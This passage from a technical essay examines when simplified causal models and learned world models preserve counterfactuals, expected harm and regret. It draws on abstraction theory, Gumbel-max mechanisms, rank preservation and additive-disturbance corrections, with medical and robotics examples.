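| Flip | U | 1 − U |

In both models, each action leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.5, so each model is an exact transformation of the other under identity maps. Suppose action 0 is the default and utility equals the outcome. In Same, the choice of action doesn't change anyone's outcome, so the expected harm of action 1 is 0. In Flip, action 1 makes everyone with U = 1 worse off, so its expected harm is 0.5.

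The severity score is an exact transformation of the table of eight units for the same reason. It reproduces the survival rates, which is all the definition requires.

Beckers and Halpern show that even unrelated models can meet the definition. For any two models, we can permit no interventions and give one background setting in each a probability of 1, so that only one state of each model occurs. If τ sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other, the condition holds in both directions, even if one model describes a disease and the other traffic.

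### Matching unit by unit

Beckers and Halpern say part of the problem is that probabilities can hide differences between two models' equations. Their first remedy is to require the coarse model to be a uniform transformation of the detailed one. This means that for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background factors, some distribution over the coarse model's background factors makes the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one.

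Flip fails this test as a simplification of Same. If the coin in Same always lands on 1, the outcome is 1 under both actions. No distribution over U in Flip can reproduce this, because the outcome is always 1 under action 0 only if U is always 1, and under action 1 only if U is always 0.

This argument about a single unit generalises. Beckers and Halpern prove that a coarse model is a uniform transformation exactly when there is a third map, τ_U, from detailed units to coarse units, such that

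τ(result of i for unit u) = result of ω(i) for unit τ_U(u)

for every unit u and every permitted intervention i. To find the map, give one detailed unit a probability of 1. Every intervention then has a certain result, so the matching coarse distribution must put all its probability on coarse units with the right result for that intervention. If the list of permitted interventions is countable, the coarse units that are right for all of them still have a combined probability of 1, so at least one such unit exists. We map the detailed unit to it. (The converse is simpler and needs no condition on the list.)

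A map from detailed units to coarse units that preserves results also preserves every joint distribution over the coarse variables, for the permitted interventions. Give each coarse unit the total probability of the detailed units that map to it. Take any permitted interventions i and j, and any coarse results y and z. Because the map preserves results, a detailed unit has simplified results y under i and z under j exactly when its coarse unit has results y under ω(i) and z under ω(j). The two models therefore give this pair of results the same probability. The same argument works for any number of interventions.

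This explains why some simplifications of the disease are safe. If the only options are treatment 2 and no treatment, we can drop resistance to treatment 1. The eight units then map to four, one for each combination of robustness and allergy, with shares of 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, and the expected harm of treatment 2 is still 0.10. If we also allow treatment 1, this map no longer works, because it puts patients with different outcomes in the same coarse unit. Among patients who are neither robust nor allergic, treatment 1 saves only those who aren't resistant to it.

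In the severity model, every patient either always lives, lives only if treated, or always dies. The table also includes patients who die only on treatment 2 (10%), live only on treatment 1 (6%), or live only on treatment 2 (16%), so 32% of patients have no counterpart in the severity model.

Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, define abstraction by requiring that τ carry the detailed model's whole joint counterfactual distribution over to the coarse one. This is the relevant property for judging harm and regret, and a map between units is one way to guarantee it.

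Beckers and Halpern add two requirements before they call a coarse model an abstraction. Every coarse state must correspond to some detailed state, and τ must determine ω. Under the second requirement, a detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if the two leave the same coarse states possible. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp. In another, the switch and the lamp are unconnected, and the only permitted interventions set both by hand, either both on or both off. If we could pair interventions as we liked, we could pair flipping the switch in the first model with setting both in the second, and each model would be a uniform transformation of the other. The second requirement rules out this pairing because flipping the switch leaves the lamp's state open, while setting both does not.

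A coarse model may still have to exclude some interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its height, speed and mass, and then simplify this to its potential and kinetic energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by their rule it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. But it does change the energies in any particular case, so the coarse model is an abstraction only if we forbid setting the mass alone. If a brick has fallen on someone, we then can't use the coarse model to work out whether a lighter brick would have hurt him less.

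### Matching only some queries

A coarse model may have to answer only a few questions, so *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) defines agreement for each query separately. A coarse model is consistent for a query if it gives the same probability as the detailed model. It is consistent for a rung of Pearl's ladder if this holds for every query on that rung that can be expressed in the coarse model's variables.

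A cancer drug that patients take in two doses illustrates the difference. The full course helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take it. The coarse model drops wealth and merges the two doses into one variable for whether the patient completed the course. This model is consistent with the detailed one only on the lowest rung, prediction from observation. It correctly predicts that about 85% of the patients who complete the course recover, but it also implies that 85% would recover if everyone completed it, whereas the detailed model gives 50%.

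The coarse model is wrong about harm too. In the detailed model, 5% of all patients would recover without the drug but not with the full course. In the coarse model, the figure is about 1.5% if its background factors are independent. Xia and Bareinboim's version of the causal hierarchy theorem implies that a coarse model that matches a detailed one on a lower rung will almost never match it on a higher one, unless further assumptions constrain it.

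The query-by-query definition is also useful on the top rung. When the outcomes are life and death, the expected harm of an action relative to a default is a single probability, and a coarse model can get it right while getting other counterfactuals wrong. For example, populations A and B in the section on regret could each serve as a model of the other for harm relative to a default, but not for hindsight regret.

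### Who broke the bottle?

Preserving every joint law is enough for harm and regret as Richens and colleagues and the decision theorists define them, but it isn't enough for judgments of actual causation. A standard example in the literature on causation shows why. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Halpern and Pearl use variables for the two throws, the two hits and the bottle:

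- SuzyHits = SuzyThrows
- BillyHits = BillyThrows and not SuzyHits
- Broken = SuzyHits or BillyHits

On their modified definition, Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so we can hold BillyHits at 0 while supposing that Suzy didn't throw. In that case the bottle survives. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's rock would still break the bottle if Billy hadn't thrown, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

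Now drop the two variables for the hits. Substituting their equations into the last one leaves

Broken = SuzyThrows or BillyThrows

This coarse model is right about the bottle for all four combinations of throws, in every unit, so it preserves every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle. But Suzy and Billy have identical roles in it. The two throws pass the test for a cause only when taken together. We would have obtained the same coarse model if Billy's rock had arrived first.

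The joint laws cover only the interventions that the coarse model permits. To identify Suzy as the cause, we intervened to hold BillyHits fixed, but the coarse model has dropped that variable. Permitting interventions on BillyHits would expose the problem, because forcing it to 1 breaks the bottle even if nobody throws, and no intervention on the throws corresponds to that.

In this example, we need to restore only BillyHits, the variable for the threat that Suzy's rock pre-empted. With BillyHits but not SuzyHits, the same test still identifies Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as the cause. If we keep SuzyHits and drop BillyHits, the test identifies neither throw, because no variable records that Billy's rock missed.

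A coarse model must also keep the variable KilledByDisease, because we hold it at 0 to establish that treatment 2 killed a patient who would have died anyway. Without this variable, the share of patients whom treatment 2 harms when all three options are available falls from 20% to 16%, although the joint distribution hasn't changed.

Which variable matters depends on whose action we are judging. The possible case against treatment 1 relied on holding KilledByDrug fixed instead, so a model for judging both treatments should keep both variables.

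### Merging patients who respond differently

Modellers often simplify by ignoring a trait and averaging over people with and without it. The averaged survival rates are correct, but they can lose information about harm that the separate rates contained.

Suppose half of the patients in two towns, North and South, carry a gene that lets them survive a disease untreated. Everyone else dies of it untreated. The towns differ in who responds to the treatment:

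| Patients | Survive untreated | Survive treated in North | Survive treated in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (half) | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Non-carriers (half) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 80% |

In North, the treatment kills 40% of the carriers, all of whom would have lived without it. Carriers are half of the population, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In South, everyone the treatment fails to save would have died anyway, so the expected harm is 0. These figures are exact even though each patient has only one recorded outcome, because once we know whether a patient carries the gene, we know what would have happened to her untreated. A trial that recorded the gene would therefore reveal the harm.

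A model that ignores the gene contains only the survival rates in the bottom row, which are the same for both towns. Those rates allow a range of harms, and the two towns lie at opposite ends of it.

The merged model also hides a better policy. If doctors in North treated only the non-carriers, everyone would live.

A trait doesn't have to predict survival perfectly to be worth keeping. Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers survive untreated, while the rates for treated patients stay as they are. The overall survival rates are still 0.5 untreated and 0.8 treated. If we apply the bounds on harm to each group and average them, the expected harm is between 0.15 and 0.20 in North and between 0 and 0.05 in South.

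Dropping the gene from the list of modelled variables does no damage if we move it into the background. For North, the model would then have 30% of patients living either way, 20% living only if untreated and 50% living only if treated. These figures give the full joint distribution of survival with and without treatment, and they yield the right harm for the town as a whole. The modeller loses this information by averaging the survival rates and building a new model from the averages.

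### Merging actions and outcomes

Modellers also merge different actions, or different states of a patient, under one name. In another example from Xia and Bareinboim, a researcher adds HDL and LDL cholesterol together and studies how the total affects heart disease. In their simplified model, each kind is either high or low. If only LDL is high, the probability of heart disease is 0.9, and if only HDL is high, it is 0.1. The total is the same in both cases, so no model based on it can give the right probability for both.

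Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition rules out such merges. If τ gives two detailed states the same coarse description, each coarse variable's equation must give the same coarse value for both, whatever the background factors are. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can match all the detailed model's counterfactuals if and only if this condition holds for the detailed model or for another model with the same counterfactual probabilities. In the cholesterol example, the difference between LDL and HDL satisfies the condition, because having both high has the same effect as having neither high.

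The condition must cover every setting of the background factors, because a merge can preserve averages and still violate it. Suppose a modeller merges treatments 1 and 2 into one action called "treated". Both have a survival rate of 0.8, so the merged action does too, whichever drug the doctor uses. But 32% of patients would survive on one drug and die on the other. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm of "treated" could be 0 or 0.10, depending on the drug.

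According to Ibeling and Icard, this requirement is the second half of what statisticians have long called the stable unit treatment value assumption, which says that a treatment has no hidden versions with different outcomes for the same unit. In their example, a modeller may merge 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin into "took aspirin" if each person's outcome would be the same at every dose, but not if only the average outcomes would be the same.

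In practice, simplifications often break the condition, or nobody can check whether they do. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) suggests treating a coarse action as a probability distribution over the detailed actions it covers. In the paper's example, an analyst sorts three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". One cheap plan pays 90% of claims and the other pays 10%. One insurer offers the 90% and 10% plans in the ratio 4:1, and a second insurer offers them in the ratio 1:4. If customers get cheap plans in those proportions, the cheap plans pay 74% of claims at the first insurer and 26% at the second.

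In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) similarly weight each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention by how likely it is. They do this because someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody has this in mind when setting a thermostat.

For harm, this approach gives the right answer for a policy but can give the wrong one for a person. If a hospital tosses a coin between treatments 1 and 2, the expected harm of "treated" is 0.05, the average of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2. If a patient then dies, she is equally likely to have taken either drug, because both have the same death rate, and the probability that she would have lived untreated is 0.25. Once we look up which drug she took, that probability becomes 0 for treatment 1 or 0.5 for treatment 2, so the coarse model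 is wrong in either case. Its outcomes also depend partly on chance, even when we know everything about the patient.

Merging outcomes creates a different problem, which a map between units can't prevent. Suppose everyone survives with or without a treatment, but the treatment disables the half who would otherwise have been healthy and cures the half who would otherwise have been disabled. If good health has utility 1 and disability has utility 0.5, the treatment's expected harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A coarse model that records only survival is accurate for every unit under every action, but it puts the expected harm at 0 whatever utility we assign to being alive. Preserving joint laws over the coarse variables therefore guarantees correct judgments about harm only if people's utility depends on nothing that the coarse outcomes leave out.

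### How large can the error be?

Few coarse models match a detailed one perfectly, so designers need to know how much a small mismatch matters. One measure of mismatch is the total variation distance, e, between two joint laws. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two laws assign to the same set of outcome combinations, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their cell probabilities. Moving a share e of the patients between cells turns one law into the other.

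Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. A patient's harm is always between 0 and R, so moving her to another cell changes it by at most R, and moving a share e of patients changes expected harm by at most eR. The same bound holds for hindsight regret if e is measured between the joint distributions of the outcomes under all the options.

We can also bound what an agent loses by acting on the coarse model. Suppose e is the largest distance for any action paired with the default. Each action's expected utility is then off by at most eR, and its expected harm also by at most eR, so its expected harm-penalized utility is off by at most (1 + λ)eR. In the worst case, the coarse model overrates the action it recommends by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount. The agent therefore loses at most

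2(1 + λ)eR

The severity score shows how loose these bounds can be. Here are the joint laws for no treatment and treatment 2:

| | Table of eight units | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lives only if untreated | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lives only if treated | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dies either way | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each cell differs by 0.10, so e is 0.20. With R = 1, expected harm could be off by 0.20, but the actual error is 0.10. When the outcomes are life and death and both survival rates are correct, the error in expected harm is always half of e, because any change in harm shifts all four cells by the same amount.

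The bound on the loss is looser still. At λ = 4, an agent that believes the severity score gives treatment 2 and scores 0.8 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.4. Leaving patients untreated would have scored 0.5, so the agent loses 0.1, while the general bound is 2.0. A tighter bound holds when the choice is between the default and one other action and the survival rates are correct. The default's score is then exactly right, so the loss can't exceed λ times the error in expected harm, or 0.4 here.

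Total variation is a poor measure for numerical outcomes because it ignores how close two values are. If a modeller rounds continuous symptom scores from an antipsychotic trial to the nearest point, the total variation distance between the original and rounded scores is 1, and the bound allows an error as large as the whole scale.

Beckers and colleagues instead measure the size of each discrepancy between the coarse model and the detailed one. For every unit and intervention, they simplify the detailed model's result and compare it with the coarse model's prediction, using whatever measure of distance suits the application. For probabilistic models, they average this distance over the units for each intervention and take the largest average. Since there may be several ways to match detailed units with coarse ones, they choose the one that makes this value smallest.

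If we measure distance in utility, this also limits the error in harm. Changing a person's utility under the action by some amount changes her harm by at most that amount, and the same is true of her utility under the default. So if the average discrepancy is at most α for each action, expected harm is off by at most 2α. Rounding shifts each score by at most half a point, so it changes expected harm by at most one point. That limit is 200 times the antipsychotic's expected harm in Richens and colleagues' model.

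If the average distance is zero, the coarse model gives the right distribution for every permitted intervention. The converse is false, although a proposition in the same paper includes it. Same and Flip give the same distributions for both interventions, but only two maps between their units preserve the probabilities, one that leaves U alone and one that swaps its values. The first makes every prediction about action 1 wrong, and the second makes every prediction about action 0 wrong. With a distance of 1 for a wrong outcome, the two models are therefore as far apart as possible.

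Errors can also grow when a modeller simplifies an approximate model. Beckers and colleagues point out that the distance between two detailed states may be unrelated to the distance between their coarse versions. For example, if the coarse version of a blood pressure model records only "normal" or "high", an error of one point can put a patient near the threshold in the wrong category.

All these bounds apply to averages over patients who haven't yet been treated. After a rare event, such as a death on a fairly safe treatment, the error can be much larger. If both models assign the event probability p, the bound for people who experienced it is eR/p.

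The bounds don't cover actual causation. The coarse model of Suzy and Billy has the same joint laws as the detailed one, so e is zero, but it doesn't determine who broke the bottle.

### Matching expected values only

Many programs that learn world models aim at something weaker than matching distributions. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and co-authors proposed value equivalence as a standard for models in reinforcement learning. They consider a set of policies and a set of functions v, each of which assigns a value to every state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for each of these policies and functions, it gives the right answer for

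E[reward + γ v(next state)]

from every starting state, where γ is a discount on later rewards. An agent uses this quantity to evaluate and improve its plans, so any detail that doesn't affect it is dispensable. Grimm and co-authors argue that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with a learned model that didn't have to reproduce the board.

A value-equivalent model for choosing a treatment could assign a utility of exactly 0.5 to every untreated patient and 0.8 to every treated patient. These averages are right, although each real patient either lives, with utility 1, or dies, with utility 0. In this model, treatment makes everyone better off by 0.3, so its expected harm and hindsight regret are both 0. An exact transformation would at least have to get the probabilities of life and death right.

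The investment assistant would have a similar problem if its model replaced Alice's uncertain return with the average of $100. Multiplying her investment by 20 would then look like a certain gain, and the calculated expected harm would be zero instead of about $158.

Value equivalence becomes stricter as the sets of policies and functions grow. Grimm and co-authors show that if the sets include every policy and every function, a model is value equivalent only if it has the environment's own transition probabilities and expected rewards. Even this model, which counts as perfect in reinforcement learning, doesn't determine the joint law.

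An agent that only has to choose between actions can use a very coarse model if someone has already calculated the harm from a better one. It could store each action's expected utility and its expected harm relative to the default. It could then maximise harm-penalized utility at any λ without representing individual patients.

The stored harms go out of date if the hospital adopts a different default, or if the population changes in a way that alters the harm but not the survival rates. The agent also cannot use them to judge an individual death.

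## Can a world model learn the right counterfactuals from data?

The designers in the previous section could check a coarse model against a detailed one, but most learned world models have no detailed model to be checked against. A robot learns from records of transitions. Each record lists the situation, the action taken and what happened next, so it contains the result of only one action.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows why more records don't help, using two models much like Same and Flip, which we can call Equal and Opposite. In both, a hidden quantity U follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the outcome of action a is U. The outcome of action b is also U in Equal, but −U in Opposite. Since the bell curve is symmetric, U and −U have the same distribution, so the two models give the same outcome probabilities for each action. But if an agent took action a and the outcome was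 1.5, the outcome under action b would have been 1.5 according to Equal and −1.5 according to Opposite.

If utility is the outcome and a is the default, action b has an expected harm of 0 in Equal and about 0.8 in Opposite. Training rewards a model for fitting the records, and these two models fit equally well no matter how many records there are. This is a very small example of the causal hierarchy theorem.

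A model can also learn the wrong average effect of an action from records if a hidden factor influenced the choice of action, as at the casino. Yang and colleagues prove that a model fitted to records predicts the effects of interventions correctly if the recorded history includes everything except chance that influenced the choice, and the records cover the actions in question. From here on, we assume that the model predicts the effects of every intervention correctly.

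### Holding the circumstances fixed

A comparison between two actions is counterfactual only if both branches share hidden circumstances. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this the same-world constraint. Suppose a robot drops an object, and we want to know if a different grasp would have held it. A video model can generate a realistic film of the other grasp, but if the object in the film is lighter or less slippery than the real one, the film doesn't show whether that grasp would have held the real object.

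Many world models use random numbers to generate outcomes, so an obvious way to hold the circumstances fixed is to reuse the same numbers for both actions. The two treatments show how this can go wrong. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each patient, and she lives if the number is below the survival rate for her treatment.

- If the program reuses the number when it changes the treatment, it has reinvented the severity score, which puts the expected harm at 0 for both treatments.
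- If it draws a new number for each action, survival with and without treatment are independent. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for both treatments.

In the detailed model, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2. Neither method can distinguish the two treatments, so each gets the expected harm right for only one.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a general reason. In a generative model, we can relabel the random numbers separately for each action without changing any prediction about a single action. But this usually changes the counterfactuals, unless the relabelling is the same for every action. A number that stands for a gust from the left under one action might stand for a gust from the right under another, and we can't tell from the records.

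Yang and colleagues try to solve the problem with a round-trip test during training. The program infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, predicts the outcome of another action, infers the circumstances again from that prediction, and checks that they give the original outcome under the original action. This catches some inconsistent models, but Opposite passes. From an outcome of 1.5 under action a, the program infers that U is 1.5 and predicts −1.5 under action b. From −1.5 under b, it again infers that U is 1.5, which gives 1.5 under a. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two models in the paper's proof.

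To choose between them, a modeller needs evidence from outside the records or an assumption about how hidden circumstances affect outcomes.

### Three answers about one patient

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, study outcomes that fall into categories. We can read one of their examples as a patient who may be in any of four conditions the next day, numbered in no particular order:

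| Condition | Probability with the drug | Probability without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The patient took the drug and is in condition 2. What condition would she have been in without it?

One possible mechanism draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one interval per condition, each as long as that condition's probability. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, condition 2 runs from 0.25 to 0.5 with the drug, so her number must be in that range. Without the drug, condition 1 has no interval, condition 2 runs from 0 to 0.25, and condition 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.5, so she would have been in condition 3.

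A second mechanism swaps the intervals for conditions 3 and 4. Her number is still between 0.25 and 0.5, but with that number she would now have been in condition 4 without the drug. Both mechanisms reproduce the table exactly.

Oberst and Sontag find it unintuitive that withholding the drug would have moved her from condition 2 to condition 3, because withholding it makes condition 3 less likely and leaves the probability of condition 2 unchanged. They propose a requirement called counterfactual stability, which says that a change of action can move someone from the outcome that happened to another outcome only if it makes the other outcome more likely relative to the one that happened. Under this requirement, she could only have stayed in condition 2 or moved to condition 4.

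The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this requirement. It gives each possible outcome a random score and adds the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest total occurs. The scores come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome occurs with its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep scores consistent with what happened, replace the probabilities with those for the other action, and see which outcome now has the highest total. For this patient, the calculation gives a 77% probability of condition 2 and a 23% probability of condition 4.

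The method needs only the outcome probabilities for each action, so a modeller can add it to a finished world model with discrete states. It then gives an answer to every counterfactual question about those states. The assumption seems reasonable when a treatment mostly shifts the odds between outcomes that were already possible, but less so when the treatment brings a danger of its own.

Treatment 2 poses such a danger. When the only outcomes are life and death, only the difference between their two random scores matters. Each patient has a single value for this difference, and she lives if it is above a threshold set by her treatment. The Gumbel-max mechanism is then equivalent to the severity score, and it implies that the doctor is not to blame for any death.

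The answer changes if we split death into death from the disease and death from the allergic reaction. Untreated patients never die of the reaction, and patients on treatment 2 die only of it. For a patient who died of the reaction, the Gumbel-max mechanism now gives a 28% probability that she would have lived untreated, and the expected harm rises from 0 to about 0.056. Both figures are still too low, since the detailed model gives 50% and 0.10. The change in harm is also worrying, because we only relabelled the deaths and nobody's outcome under any treatment has changed.

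Oberst and Sontag propose their method for choosing patient records for doctors to review, not for deciding blame. It finds records in which a treatment policy learned by a computer would probably have led to a very different result. In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they show that such a review can expose dangerous assumptions in a policy that standard evaluations rate too highly. A wrong counterfactual may waste a reviewer's time or leave a bad policy undetected, but the doctor can still check the rest of the record.

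### Outcomes that reveal the hidden factor

For continuous outcomes such as blood pressure, modellers often assume that the outcome is invertible in the noise, as in the bijective models mentioned earlier, which lets them work out the hidden factor from what happened. This makes the inference step exact, but it doesn't guarantee a correct counterfactual, since Equal and Opposite are both invertible.

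The missing condition is that the hidden factor pushes the outcome in the same direction under every action. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies when invertible models have identifiable counterfactuals. In one of the simplest cases, a single measured outcome always rises with the hidden factor, which is independent of the outcome's other causes. Everyone then keeps the same rank under every action. If a patient's blood pressure is at the 90th percentile among people on a drug, then without the drug it would be at the 90th percentile among people not taking it. This rules out Opposite, which would move her to the 10th percentile.

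Rank preservation is plausible when one trait, such as general frailty, mostly determines the outcome whichever treatment the doctor chooses. It fails when the people who do best under one action do badly under another, such as robust patients who are allergic to treatment 2.

Rank preservation is also a biased assumption for measuring harm. Suppose two patients would have scores of 10 and 20 untreated, and the treatment produces scores of 15 and 25. If they keep their ranks, both gain 5 points and nobody is harmed. If they swap ranks, one gains 15 points and the other loses 5. Restoring the original order of a swapped pair never increases the total harm. So of all the joint distributions that fit the data, the one that preserves ranks has the lowest expected harm, as long as utility rises with the outcome. With two options, it also has the lowest hindsight regret.

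In the antipsychotic trials, if improvements on the drug and on placebo follow bell curves of equal width, preserving ranks means that every patient gains exactly 10.4 points from the drug, so the expected harm is 0. But as we saw earlier, trial results of this kind are also consistent with an expected harm of up to 11.3 points. An agent that learns its counterfactuals by preserving ranks will estimate the least harm the data allow, however harm-averse its designers make it.

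### Conditions that settle every counterfactual

Chen and Du extend the idea of a consistent direction to whole systems of variables. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling the values of each background factor, one for one, while keeping their probabilities and effects. The relabelling must be the same whatever values the factor's fellow causes take, which excludes the action-dependent relabelling that makes random numbers unreliable. Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree about every counterfactual. They then show that all models compatible with the data are isomorphic under four conditions:

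- The modeller knows an order in which the variables arise, with causes before effects.
- The background factors of different variables are independent, which excludes hidden common causes.
- Each variable always rises, or always falls, with its own background factor.
- The modeller knows the joint distribution of the observed variables, and it has positive density everywhere.

Under these conditions, observational data alone determine every counterfactual. The second condition is plausible if the modeller has measured everything that influences more than one variable, but that is rare in medicine. The last condition excludes yes-or-no outcomes such as survival.

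The third condition becomes more complicated when a variable has several components. Suppose it consists of blood pressure and pulse. Each has the same average and spread in people who take a drug and people who don't, but the two are correlated only in people who don't. Chen and Du's method takes the components in a fixed order. If blood pressure comes first, a patient on the drug would have had the same blood pressure without it, but a different pulse. If pulse comes first, she would have had the same pulse but a different blood pressure. Both orders fit the data, so the modeller has to justify the choice from physiology.

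Chen and Du tested their theory on artificial systems for which they could calculate the true counterfactuals. In one set of 50 systems, with three to eight variables each, their best neural network had an average error of 0.37 after training on observational data. The error rose to 0.64 when they removed the monotonic structure, to 1.69 when they allowed dependent background factors, and to 2.64 when they reversed the causal order. The margins of error for the last two averages are larger than the averages themselves. The systems met all four conditions by design, so the experiment shows that the method can work when those conditions are met. A hospital would still have to find out whether its patients meet them.

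### Disturbances that add to the action

A simpler assumption is that the hidden disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the agent does. The counterfactual is then easy to calculate. We take what happened and add the difference between the model's average predictions for the two actions:

outcome under b = observed outcome under a + (average prediction for b − average prediction for a)

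*Counterfactual World Models* illustrates this with a boat in a hidden current. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres in whatever direction it heads. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres west of where it started, so the current must have carried it 3 metres west. Had it headed east, it would have ended up 7 metres east. An ordinary world model would still predict 10 metres east, because it doesn't use the first trip to infer the current.

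*Counterfactual World Models* proves that no other rule is exact in every additive system. It also explains why many physical systems are nearly additive over short periods. The motor and the current both push the boat gradually, and the boat's heading can change the current's effect only by taking the boat to a place where the current is different, which takes time. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, halving the step length roughly quarters the ratio of the rule's squared error to the squared error from ignoring the observed outcome.

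This works less well the more the disturbance varies from place to place. In simulations where each move took the boat about one boat length, the rule was almost perfect when the eddies in the current were 1,000 boat lengths across. Its squared error was 8% as large as that of the best prediction that ignored the outcome when the eddies were 5 boat lengths across, and 49% as large when they were 1.25 boat lengths across.

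The additive rule fails when the disturbance multiplies the action instead of adding to it. Suppose motors of a certain type move a robot 9 metres on average when told to move it 10, but this one is badly worn and moves it only 8. If told to move the robot 10 metres in reverse, it would have moved it 8 metres backwards. The average prediction is 9 metres backwards, and the rule subtracts another metre to give 10, which doubles the error from 1 metre to 2.

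Data can sometimes reveal such a failure. An additive disturbance produces the same spread of outcomes under every action, so if the spreads differ, the disturbance isn't additive. But equal spreads don't prove that a disturbance is additive, because they also occur in Opposite, where the disturbance isn't additive. A modeller has to argue from physics that the current adds its own force, or test the assumption in a setting where both outcomes can be observed.

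The assumption is often far too strong for people. If a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's utility, it harms either everybody or nobody, so a counterfactual measure of harm adds no information. The assumption matters less for a boat, because utility needn't be additive even when position is. If the goal is to reach a mooring, a change of heading that shifts the boat's position by the same amount in every current will make it reach the mooring in some currents and miss it in others.

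### Tests in resettable simulators

A simulator can restore a boat's starting state and replay the same disturbance from the current with a different action, which is impossible with a real boat. Replaying it this way gives researchers the true counterfactual, at least for the simulated world.

*Counterfactual World Models* reports experiments of this kind with seven simulators, including a robot hand, a ball on a string that must land in a cup, a liquid-transport task, and an underwater vehicle. The world models received images and learned only from ordinary transitions. For each test event, the researchers drew a hidden disturbance, such as an error added to a motor's target position, and ran one action. They then reset the simulator and ran three other actions with the same disturbance. The training data included none of these alternative outcomes.

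The main measure is the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. In a second test, the program had to find a command that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred:

| Method | Variation explained, four simulators | Goals reached, five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% | 9–25% |
| Perfect knowledge of the simulator, but not of the outcome | 49–51% | 14–23% |
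| World model with the additive correction | 86–96% | 35–69% |

The middle row is the most informative. A planner with a perfect model of the simulator's interventions did worse than one with an imperfect model and one observed outcome. When the researchers gave the corrected model outcomes from other events, it explained almost none of the variation, which shows that the improvement came from information about the particular disturbance. On the underwater vehicle, the correction explained 71–74% of the variation with the standard amount of training data, but 90–94% with sixteen times as much.

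The correction also failed where the theory predicted it would. When a fault in the robot hand scaled the command instead of adding to it, the correction explained at most 11% of the variation, while the uncorrected model explained 41–42%. The correction also failed on a block-pushing task, because a small disturbance can determine whether the robot touches the block. Even with exact average predictions from the simulator, it did worse on that task than ignoring the outcome.

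These results are good evidence that a learned model can answer counterfactual questions about some physical systems, but weaker evidence about harm to people. In the main experiments, the researchers chose disturbances that were additive or nearly so, as a separate force would be. The question of whether an allergic patient was also robust involves nothing like a separate force.

Yang and colleagues propose a more ambitious model for tasks like pushing blocks, where an action's effect depends heavily on hidden circumstances. The model infers properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then works out which objects would touch under a different action. It should also reject a new plan that would too often do worse than the current one in the same circumstances. This rule limits the probability of harm. They describe tests with cloned simulator states and matched random seeds but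 report no results. A matched seed gives a true counterfactual only if each random number controls the same physical event in both branches. If the new action causes an extra collision that uses a random number, every later event may receive a different one.

### Predictions that are only called counterfactual

Some papers use the word "counterfactual" for predictions about actions the agent is still considering. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, study world models that confuse actions with similar-looking results. In a maze with identical corridors, for example, turning left and turning right may produce almost the same image but lead to different places. They train a model to distinguish between such futures. It reached the goal in 78.9% of maze trials, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. In trials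 where a robot had to push a partly hidden object, it reached the goal 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the best alternative.

This is a useful improvement, but the model answers an interventional question, namely what will happen if the agent turns left, given what it has seen so far. It never uses the result of one turn to infer what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had turned the other way. Zhou and Zhang say that they use causal language in this practical sense and make no claims about identifiability. Their simulator supplies the outcomes of alternative actions, but they use these to check whether the model distinguishes actions with different outcomes, not whether it correctly infers what another action would have led to after a particular event.

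A reader can usually tell the two uses apart by checking whether the prediction uses an observed outcome as an input. If it doesn't, the paper's results give little evidence of whether the model can judge harm or blame after the fact.

### What robust agents must learn

Perhaps an agent would have to learn the right counterfactuals if its environment changed often enough. A result by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, seems to point in this direction. They prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large set of changes, each of which intervenes on some of the variables. The model is exact if the agent's choices are optimal after every change, and approximately right if they are nearly optimal.

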